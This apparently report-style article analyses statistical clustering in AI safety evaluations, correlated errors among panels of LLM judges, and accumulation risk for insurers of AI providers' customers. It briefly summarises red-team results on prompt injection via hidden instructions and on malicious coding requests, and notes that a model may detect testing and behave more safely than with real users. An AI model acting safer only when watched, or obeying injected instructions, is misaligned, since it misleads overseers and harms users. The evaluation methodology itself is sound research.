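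The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports how its longer conversations about elections were clustered. Anthropic ran twelve scenarios ten times each and reported appropriate behaviour in 91 percent of the 120 conversations on the website, with a margin of error of 5 points, which is the margin for 120 independent conversations. That margin is adequate for a claim about these twelve scenarios only, but for a claim about election misuse in general it would be about 10 points if ρ between conversations from the same scenario were 0.3.

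When a safety test repeats each prompt, the margin of error depends on how much the model's responses to the same prompt vary. Anthropic's September card reports a test that gave Mythos 5.1 each of 61 malicious programming requests ten times, and the model refused 90.3 percent of the time. The table doesn't include margins of error. The 95 percent margin would be 2.3 percentage points if all 610 attempts were independent, and 7.4 points if the model always treated a given request the same way.

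The most informative table in that card reports results by attempt and by scenario. An automated attacker tried 200 times in each of 40 scenarios to make a model follow instructions hidden in its working material. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios. If attempts had succeeded independently at that rate, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one success. Readers can therefore tell that the successes were clustered, even though the card doesn't mention ρ.

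### A campaign is one trial

Outside testers often adapt each request to the model's earlier answers instead of working through a fixed list. Kaur argues that a series of these requests counts as one trial, however long it is, because each request depends on the ones before it. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first.

In a test reported in the September card, the firm 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts on cyberattacks and obtained nothing that an attacker could use. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the share of prompts that succeed would be about 0.045 percent. If they came from 20 independent campaigns, the upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed would be 14 percent. Anthropic does not report how many separate attempts the prompts formed.

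After a single clean campaign, the rule's exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent on how often such campaigns succeed, which is practically no information. The campaign can still be good evidence about the model. Suppose it would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail if the model is acceptable than if it is unsafe. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to distinguish equally well between harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. A longer campaign may be more likely to expose an unsafe model, which makes it a stronger trial, but it still counts as one trial.

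A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself make a campaign's failure strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. Even five independent failures would then be weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. All these success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

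To measure the first rate, testers can run the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe, just as a laboratory checks a test on a known positive sample. Kaur finds that developers often build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. The check will overstate the campaign's power to detect harmful behavior if the new model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves more safely than it would with real users. Repeating the campaign would not correct this, because the model could recognize every repetition.

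## Panels of several models that make the same mistakes

If a single model counts as only one unit in a claim about models in general, the natural remedy is to use several. Researchers who use language models as judges often ask a panel of models from different companies to assess each answer, then take the majority verdict. A panel helps more when its members make different mistakes.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

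The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that their errors are independent (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*). Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 68 percent of the time, a majority vote among nine is right about 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

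The second half of the theorem can fail when votes are not independent. Braha and de Aguiar describe a 1989 result by Boland and colleagues that a single influential source, such as an opinion leader, can cap a group's accuracy no matter how many voters join.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the theorem on nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations for an event. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

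Kohli recorded a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict, then calculated the correlation between every pair of judges across the items. On MNLI the 36 correlations averaged 0.391. The nine verdicts on an item form a cluster, so the usual formula gives an effective number of votes:

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of five already averaged 1.96.

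The formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated, but here the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore also calculated n_eff as k/λ, where k is the number of judges and λ is the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This n_eff ranges from k when the judges are independent (λ = 1) to 1 when they always err together (λ = k). When every pair has the same correlation ρ, λ equals 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the two formulas agree. On MNLI, λ was 4.17, so n_eff was 2.16.

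Kohli's 95 percent interval for the first estimate, 2.07 to 2.31, comes from resampling items, so it doesn't show how the result would change with other judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026) later provided some evidence on that in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, which used the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The effective number of votes was between 1.97 and 2.23.

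### Shared difficulty and shared error

Judges can err on the same items simply because those items are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels by how much the human labellers disagreed, and measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each level. Kohli then simulated the panel by drawing each judge's verdict independently at those rates and taking the majority. The table also includes RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

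| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| n_eff of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than that of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of this gap when items were grouped into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5 percent with ten levels. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

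Human disagreement may be a poor measure of what models find difficult, so a better one could explain more of the correlation. Shared errors reduce the panel's accuracy equally whether they come from hard items or from weaknesses peculiar to current models, but the cause affects the remedy. Different judges might avoid a mistake peculiar to current models but would still struggle with an item that is hard for everyone.

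Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

For comparison, Kohli estimated an n_eff of 4.0 to 5.8 for human labellers by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers. Labels drawn this way are correlated only through the difficulty of the item, so the estimate leaves out any other correlation between real people. It also uses ten votes rather than nine; with nine, the same correlations would give 3.9 to 5.5. People had a further advantage because their own majority defined the correct answer. The benchmark therefore probably makes human panels look better than they are, though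 it is still well above the models' 2.2 to 2.5.

### What an effective number of votes leaves open

An n_eff of 2.18 means the share of judges who err varies from item to item as much as it would with about two independent judges. It doesn't mean the panel is as accurate as two judges. RewardBench had the lowest n_eff of the four datasets but the highest accuracy, because its judges made fewer errors.

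Individual accuracy and pairwise correlation together don't determine how often the majority is right, as Kaniovski showed in 2010 in work that Braha and de Aguiar review. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and the correlation between any two is 0.4, n_eff is 1.67. The table shows the two most extreme patterns of error that fit these numbers.

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
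|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest majority accuracy | 57.4% | 0% | 37.8% | 4.8% | 57.4% |
| Highest majority accuracy | 44.8% | 37.8% | 0% | 17.4% | 82.6% |

A majority vote of three independent judges would be right 78.4 percent of the time. A panel with positively correlated errors can do better than an independent one, or worse than any of its members. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating their effective sizes as limits on the error of a majority vote.

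The chance that every judge is wrong also differs between the two patterns. This matters because a vote cannot produce a correct answer that no member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this chance for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 percent), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The ratio is uncertain because there were so few such problems (90 percent interval 1.7 to 3.4).

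Question format had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. On a multiple-choice science test, Chen found no question that every model got wrong. When the models answered 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Correlations measured on multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore poorly predict how often models fail together in open-ended work.

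n_eff also depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. Li and colleagues asked how closely the panel's votes matched the division of opinion among people, rather than whether the majority was right. On that target, 32 judges did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. A measure of how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were put the same panels at 4.2 to 6.5 labels.

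### Agreement as evidence

Correlated errors make a unanimous verdict less reliable than it looks. Kohli's judges agreed unanimously on 319 MNLI items, and their label was wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

Someone without correct labels can't measure shared errors directly, since agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on the right one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, partly solved this problem by asking pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y", in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true.

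On three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The test could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11 percent. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. The test therefore gives a lower limit on shared error, and a low result doesn't show that the models are right.

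### Which models are most alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested on a much larger scale whether models from different companies make independent errors. They used the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For the leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Kohli's correlation records whether two judges fail on the same items, but not whether they give the same answer.

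When two models on HELM both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of the pairs that agreed most were obviously related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97 percent of their joint errors. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87 percent, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

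In a regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. This may be partly because strong models avoid the implausible options and err only on tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

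In Kohli's panel, pairs of judges from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered n_eff to 1.93.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why even a real reduction in correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

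p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In a study of 15 openly available models from five families, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

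Based on the formula, improving the models' accuracy often seems to reduce shared errors more than lowering ρ, the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 25 percent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both will accept the same 13.0 percent of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share to 11.1 percent, while lowering each model's error rate to 20 percent instead reduces it to 9.8 percent.

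### Correlated votes are not always correlated errors

A study of software packages shows how a low n_eff can mislead. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), Hirsch, Raab and colleagues asked five small models whether each of about 65,000 Linux packages used cryptography. The number of "yes" votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with the 0.38 expected if the votes were independent. The ratio of these variances, the design effect, is 3.1, which implies a ρ of about 0.52 and an n_eff of 1.6. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise n_eff above about 2.

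This ρ measures the correlation between votes rather than errors. Five perfect judges would always agree, so their n_eff would be 1. Agreement on easy packages therefore lowers n_eff just as shared mistakes do. An analyst needs to know the correct answers for at least a sample of packages to separate the two.

Hirsch and colleagues checked 390 packages by hand. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its "yes" votes that were right with the share of relevant packages it found. The majority vote at first scored 0.72, below the best model's 0.77. After they tailored the prompt to each model, the majority vote scored 0.86 and the best model 0.84. They used the same 390 packages to improve the prompts and measure the results, so the final scores are probably too high.

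### When a panel is worth using

The best-known evidence for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared a panel of three small models from different companies with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The paper measured agreement with human judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three question-answering datasets, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, while GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 and cost at least seven times as much.

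GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. Kohli argues that such results compare a panel with an average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. This criticism only partly applies to Verga and colleagues, whose panel also narrowly beat its own best member on two of the three datasets.

In Kohli's data, the majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of MNLI items, 4.5 points above the judges' average of 67.5 percent. Later studies generally find it harder to beat the best judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), taking the median score of several judges did not clearly beat the most accurate judge on any of seven panels. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of the judges scored 0.58 on one task, compared with 0.63 for the best judge and 0.65 for a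 weighted panel.

However, the best judge is easy to identify only with correct labels, and *Who Judges the Judge?* found that the best judge changed from task to task. A researcher without labels may therefore do better using a panel than guessing which judge to trust.

Panels are more promising when their members are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar quality with three answers from the best of them. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. Combining different models was more accurate than combining repeated answers from the best one, by 2.7 points on average. When the models were not matched for quality, a majority vote of three was usually less accurate than the best member alone, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

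Chen's analysis of those unmatched panels covered 455 panels of three, which were not independent because they all came from the same 15 models. Treating them as independent would have made the confidence interval for the effect of correlation about three times too narrow.

Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five or seven judges to find better combinations. Replacing at most two members of a panel of the most accurate judges raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more varied. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. These gains may shrink on new items, because they chose and evaluated the panels on the same items.

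### The spread between models

A panel's results can also be used to estimate the variance between models. On MNLI, the error rates of Kohli's nine judges had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, including some chance variation. All nine judged the same items, so part of that chance variation affected them equally and didn't add to the differences between them. The chance variance to subtract is (1 − ρ)θ(1 − θ)/n, rather than the θ(1 − θ)/n that applies when each model has its own users. Subtracting it from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

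If the nine models were independent draws from all the models that developers could build, their average would predict the error rate of a tenth with a standard error of about 2.2 points. But developers train current models on similar data with similar methods. The error rate of model j is then better described as

θⱼ = μ + F + Dⱼ

Here μ is the average over all kinds of model, F is a deviation that current models share, and Dⱼ is the deviation specific to model j. The spread between current models measures only the variance of D, because F shifts all of them equally.

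That spread is the right measure for another model of the current kind. A model built from different data by different methods would have its own F. If F varies as much between kinds of model as D does within a kind, the standard error of the prediction rises from 2.2 to 3.7 points. Testing an unlimited number of current models would lower it only to about 3.6.

Kohli's correlation of 0.39 measures whether judges fail on the same items after subtracting each judge's average error rate. That subtraction removes any shift the judges all share, so the correlation can't be used to estimate the variance of F. It is good evidence that current models have common causes of error, but estimating that variance would require several kinds of model, each counting as one observation.

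## Insuring many customers of one AI provider

An insurer that covers many customers of one AI provider must pay all their claims, and one very bad year can bankrupt it. It therefore needs to know how large the total could become, even if it has a precise estimate of the average claim rate.

In late 2025, three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked US regulators for permission to limit their cover for claims arising from AI, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). Berkley's proposed exclusion covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was only a minor part of a product. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusion yet but wanted the option.

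Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The size of each claim matters too, since 10,000 claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million. An insurer can cap what it pays on any one policy, but that cap does not limit how many policyholders claim at once. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but limited this risk by excluding any event capable of causing "widespread" incidents simultaneously, Tom's Hardware reports.

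### Ten thousand policyholders

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use the same model, and each has a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year. The insurer expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If any two policyholders' claims have a correlation of ρ = 0.02, the design effect is about 201. The standard deviation is then √201 times as large, or about 141 claims, and n_eff is about 50.

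Selling more policies, which usually makes an insurer's results more predictable, would not help here. Even with a million policyholders, the standard deviation of the number of claims would be about 141 percent of the mean.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses the market against six conditions for insurability, one of which is that losses are independent. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Most of the threats resemble risks that insurers already know. The clearest new problem is that many customers depend on the same few foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on.

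### The same ρ with and without a catastrophe

A standard deviation of 141 claims doesn't show how bad the worst years are, because two portfolios can have the same average, ρ and n_eff but very different extremes.

In one portfolio, the claim rate varies smoothly from year to year, perhaps because the model's overall quality changes. The rate follows a beta distribution, as in the beta-binomial model of repeated verdicts. With a mean of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.02, half of all years have fewer than about 45 claims, and one year in a hundred has more than about 660. The chance that half of the policyholders claim in the same year is about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

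In the other portfolio, nearly every year is ordinary, with independent claims at a rate a of 0.96 percent. But each year there is a probability q, about 1 in 1,200, of a fault in the model that raises every policyholder's chance of claiming to f, which is 50 percent. With p as the overall claim rate, the correlation is

ρ = q(1 − q)(f − a)² / [p(1 − p)]

Setting q to 1/1,214 again gives a ρ of 0.02 and an average claim rate of 1 percent. The table shows how many claims the insurer must be able to pay to get through all but the worst years.

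| Number of claims exceeded in one year out of | Independent claims | Smoothly varying rate | Rare common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 660 | 120 |
| 250 | 127 | 820 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 1,060 | 133 |
| 2,000 | 134 | 1,180 | 5,000 |

To cover all but the worst year in 250, an insurer would need enough money for 820 claims if the rate varies smoothly, but only 124 if the danger is a rare fault. The fault would ruin an insurer that held only enough for 124 claims. If the average claim is $1 million, the fault would cost about $5 billion, or 50 times the expected claims for a year.

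Past claims are a poor guide to which portfolio the insurer has. A smoothly varying rate would soon be noticeable because the number of claims would differ greatly from year to year. But with a rare fault, claims look independent until the fault happens. Ten years of records would cover 100,000 policy-years but give only ten chances to observe a fault, and there is a 99 percent chance that none would occur. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,600 years without a fault to rule out an annual probability above 1 in 1,200, and the models would have changed long before then.

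An insurer that knew ρ exactly still could not calculate the size of a catastrophe from it. A fault that occurs once in 50 years and makes about 11 percent of policyholders claim gives the same ρ as one that occurs once in 4,950 years and makes all of them claim.

### Limits, scenarios and common shocks

Because ρ gives so little information about extreme losses, insurers model the causes of joint losses directly. The example with the rare fault is a simple common-shock model. It separates claims that arise for each policyholder's own reasons from claims caused by a shared event, and gives the event its own probability and severity. A realistic version would have many possible events, each affecting a different group of policyholders. In regression with common shocks, the question is whether an estimate remains valid after a shock, but an insurer needs to know whether it could pay the resulting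 claims.

Insurers call the danger that one event will affect many of their policies accumulation risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list several possible sources:

- A defect at one of the three model providers that account for over 80 percent of deployments.
- An outage at one of the three companies that supply about 60 percent of cloud computing.
- A bug in a widely used application or a weakness common to all current models.
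- A court ruling that makes many businesses liable at once.
- Interactions between AI agents that nobody anticipated.

Insurers use scenarios when they lack claims data. They describe a specific event, work out which policyholders it would affect, and add up the payments. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include estimates of the largest probable loss and of the losses that occur once in 100 or 250 years, as existing cyberattack scenarios do. Scenarios depend on what their writers can imagine, and the probabilities attached to them are judgements. As the table shows, a 1-in-250 figure can also leave out a rare fault, so an insurer should look at the size of the worst scenario even if it seems too unlikely to affect that figure.

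An insurer can set an accumulation limit without estimating the probability of a fault. It decides how much it could afford to lose in one event and limits the number of policies that the event could affect. If it could pay about 1,100 claims, and a fault might make half of a provider's customers claim, it should insure no more than about 2,000 customers of any one provider. If the 10,000 policyholders were split equally between five providers with independent faults, a fault would lead to about 1,080 claims instead of about 5,000. The chance of a fault at one of the five would rise to about 1 in 240 per year, but the standard deviation of total claims would fall from 141 to 64.

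Such limits work only if the insurer knows what its policyholders have in common. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that using several vendors does not diversify the risk from a foundation model they all share. The paper discusses models that insurers use for their own work, but the point also applies to their customers' software. A portfolio with a hundred software vendors may depend on only three models. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same providers. The shared errors of AI judges from different companies suggest that even different models may not fail independently.

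There are also reasons to expect smaller losses than in the example. Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several kinds of model with different weaknesses, that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and that developers fix flaws quickly. They describe attacks that could disable nearly all agents at once, but these have so far only been demonstrations. A backup is most useful in an outage, which customers notice immediately. It may not help when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers, as Claude sometimes did for weeks in 2025.

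Trout and colleagues write that insurers currently manage accumulation risk mainly by excluding failures of upstream model providers and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

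### Why distance does not limit the damage

Floods and storms also cause many claims at once, and insurers have long covered them. A flood damages houses in one valley, so an insurer can limit how many policies it sells there and sell others elsewhere.

A fault in one AI model can affect customers in different countries and industries. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a white paper by Hill and Pocock that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published in March 2026, examines the gaps this leaves in existing insurance. According to Bolivar's summary of the argument in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, natural catastrophes have clearer boundaries in space and time, while failures of a widely used model can spread across industries and jurisdictions. An insurer that covers users of one model on several continents may therefore gain less protection from spreading its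 policies than one that covers users of different models in a single city.

Timing also makes it harder to tell where one event ends and another begins. A storm has a date, but a model may give harmful advice for months before anyone notices, and the resulting claims may arrive years apart. The insurer then has to decide whether the claims belong to one event. That decision affects how much it can recover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, because reinsurance contracts often set limits per event.

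In June 2026, Global Reinsurance reported Gallagher Re's warning that current evaluations of AI models don't assess whether a widely used model's failures would be correlated across policyholders. A benchmark score may help an insurer estimate the ordinary claim rate, but it provides almost no information about the probability of a shared fault or the fraction of customers the fault would harm.

### Exclusions in 2026

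The exclusions became much easier to adopt in January 2026, when standard wording became available from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy language that many US insurers use. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions for general liability policies. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

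More than 60 insurers filed to use the exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but does not require it, and Jergler reported in July that nobody yet knew how many would appear in renewed policies. That month, ISO's parent company confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents. By November, Lucas (2026) described exclusions in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* as spreading through general and professional liability policies, often when customers had not checked their cover.

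Some insurers, by contrast, are offering AI cover. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June, and that specialist policies are available with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. In March, four Chinese government bodies named AI as a priority for specialised insurance. But AI companies can't buy enough cover for the worst cases. Anthropic's IPO filing warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

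Contracts leave much of the risk with the providers' customers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A single mistake by a provider can therefore lead to thousands of claims on its customers' insurance.

### Conditions instead of blanket exclusions

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion post on the OECD.AI website, argues against blanket exclusions. It proposes that insurers require customers to manage AI risks in return for cover, for example by testing and monitoring their systems and preparing for incidents. Customers with better safeguards could pay lower premiums. This approach follows cyber insurance, where applicants answer detailed questions about their security. The post also cites the 2008 financial crisis as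 a warning, when insurers covered complex mortgage products without understanding them and some needed government rescues.

In the common-shock model, such conditions can reduce claims, but they don't make the provider's fault any less likely. A hospital that has doctors check a chatbot's advice will probably have fewer ordinary claims. It may also be less likely to suffer harm when the AI model develops a fault, which reduces the share of customers who claim. But halving that share, from 50 to 25 percent, would still leave the insurer with about 2,500 claims at once. Conditions therefore work well for ordinary AI claims, but for a shared fault the insurer also needs accumulation limits or someone else to bear part of the loss.

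The record of cyber insurance is also less encouraging than the post suggests. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. CSIS therefore proposes that licensed organisations independently verify AI systems. Its report received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea.

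### A government backstop

If a loss is too large for private insurers, a government can agree to pay the part above a certain amount. Trout and colleagues expect that private markets could absorb, with some strain, AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much larger ones. Their main precedent is the US scheme for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both layers. CSIS recommends a similar structure for AI and sketches a scheme with similar amounts.

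Both reports prefer this structure to the US terrorism insurance programme created after the September 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues call that programme a subsidy and cite evidence that it made those it protects less careful. Under the nuclear model, the industry would lose its own money before the government paid anything, so it would still have a reason to prevent accidents.

CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one regulator. A fault in an AI model could harm thousands of businesses with no regulator in common, and officials would have to decide which losses it caused. CSIS wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses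 from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides disagreed about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and they did not settle until 2024.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. It proposes a national database of AI incidents to collect that data. Reports of small shared faults could improve estimates of how often larger ones might occur, but records of ordinary claims would help little. Suppose a backstop for the 10,000 policyholders paid every claim after the first 1,500 in a year. If the claim rate varied smoothly, the backstop would pay about 0.012 claims per year on average. With the rare fault, it would pay about 2.9, more than 200 times as many, even though ρ and n_eff are the same in both cases.

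CSIS cites two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that concerns about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a specialised market to develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that a government backstop would cost nothing if they are right, because it would never have to pay. But a guarantee can encourage insurers to take more risk even if the government never pays a claim, so a government would have to charge for it. Decades without a payment would also not settle who was right, since a fault with an annual chance of 1 in 1,200 has a 96 percent chance of not occurring in 50 years.
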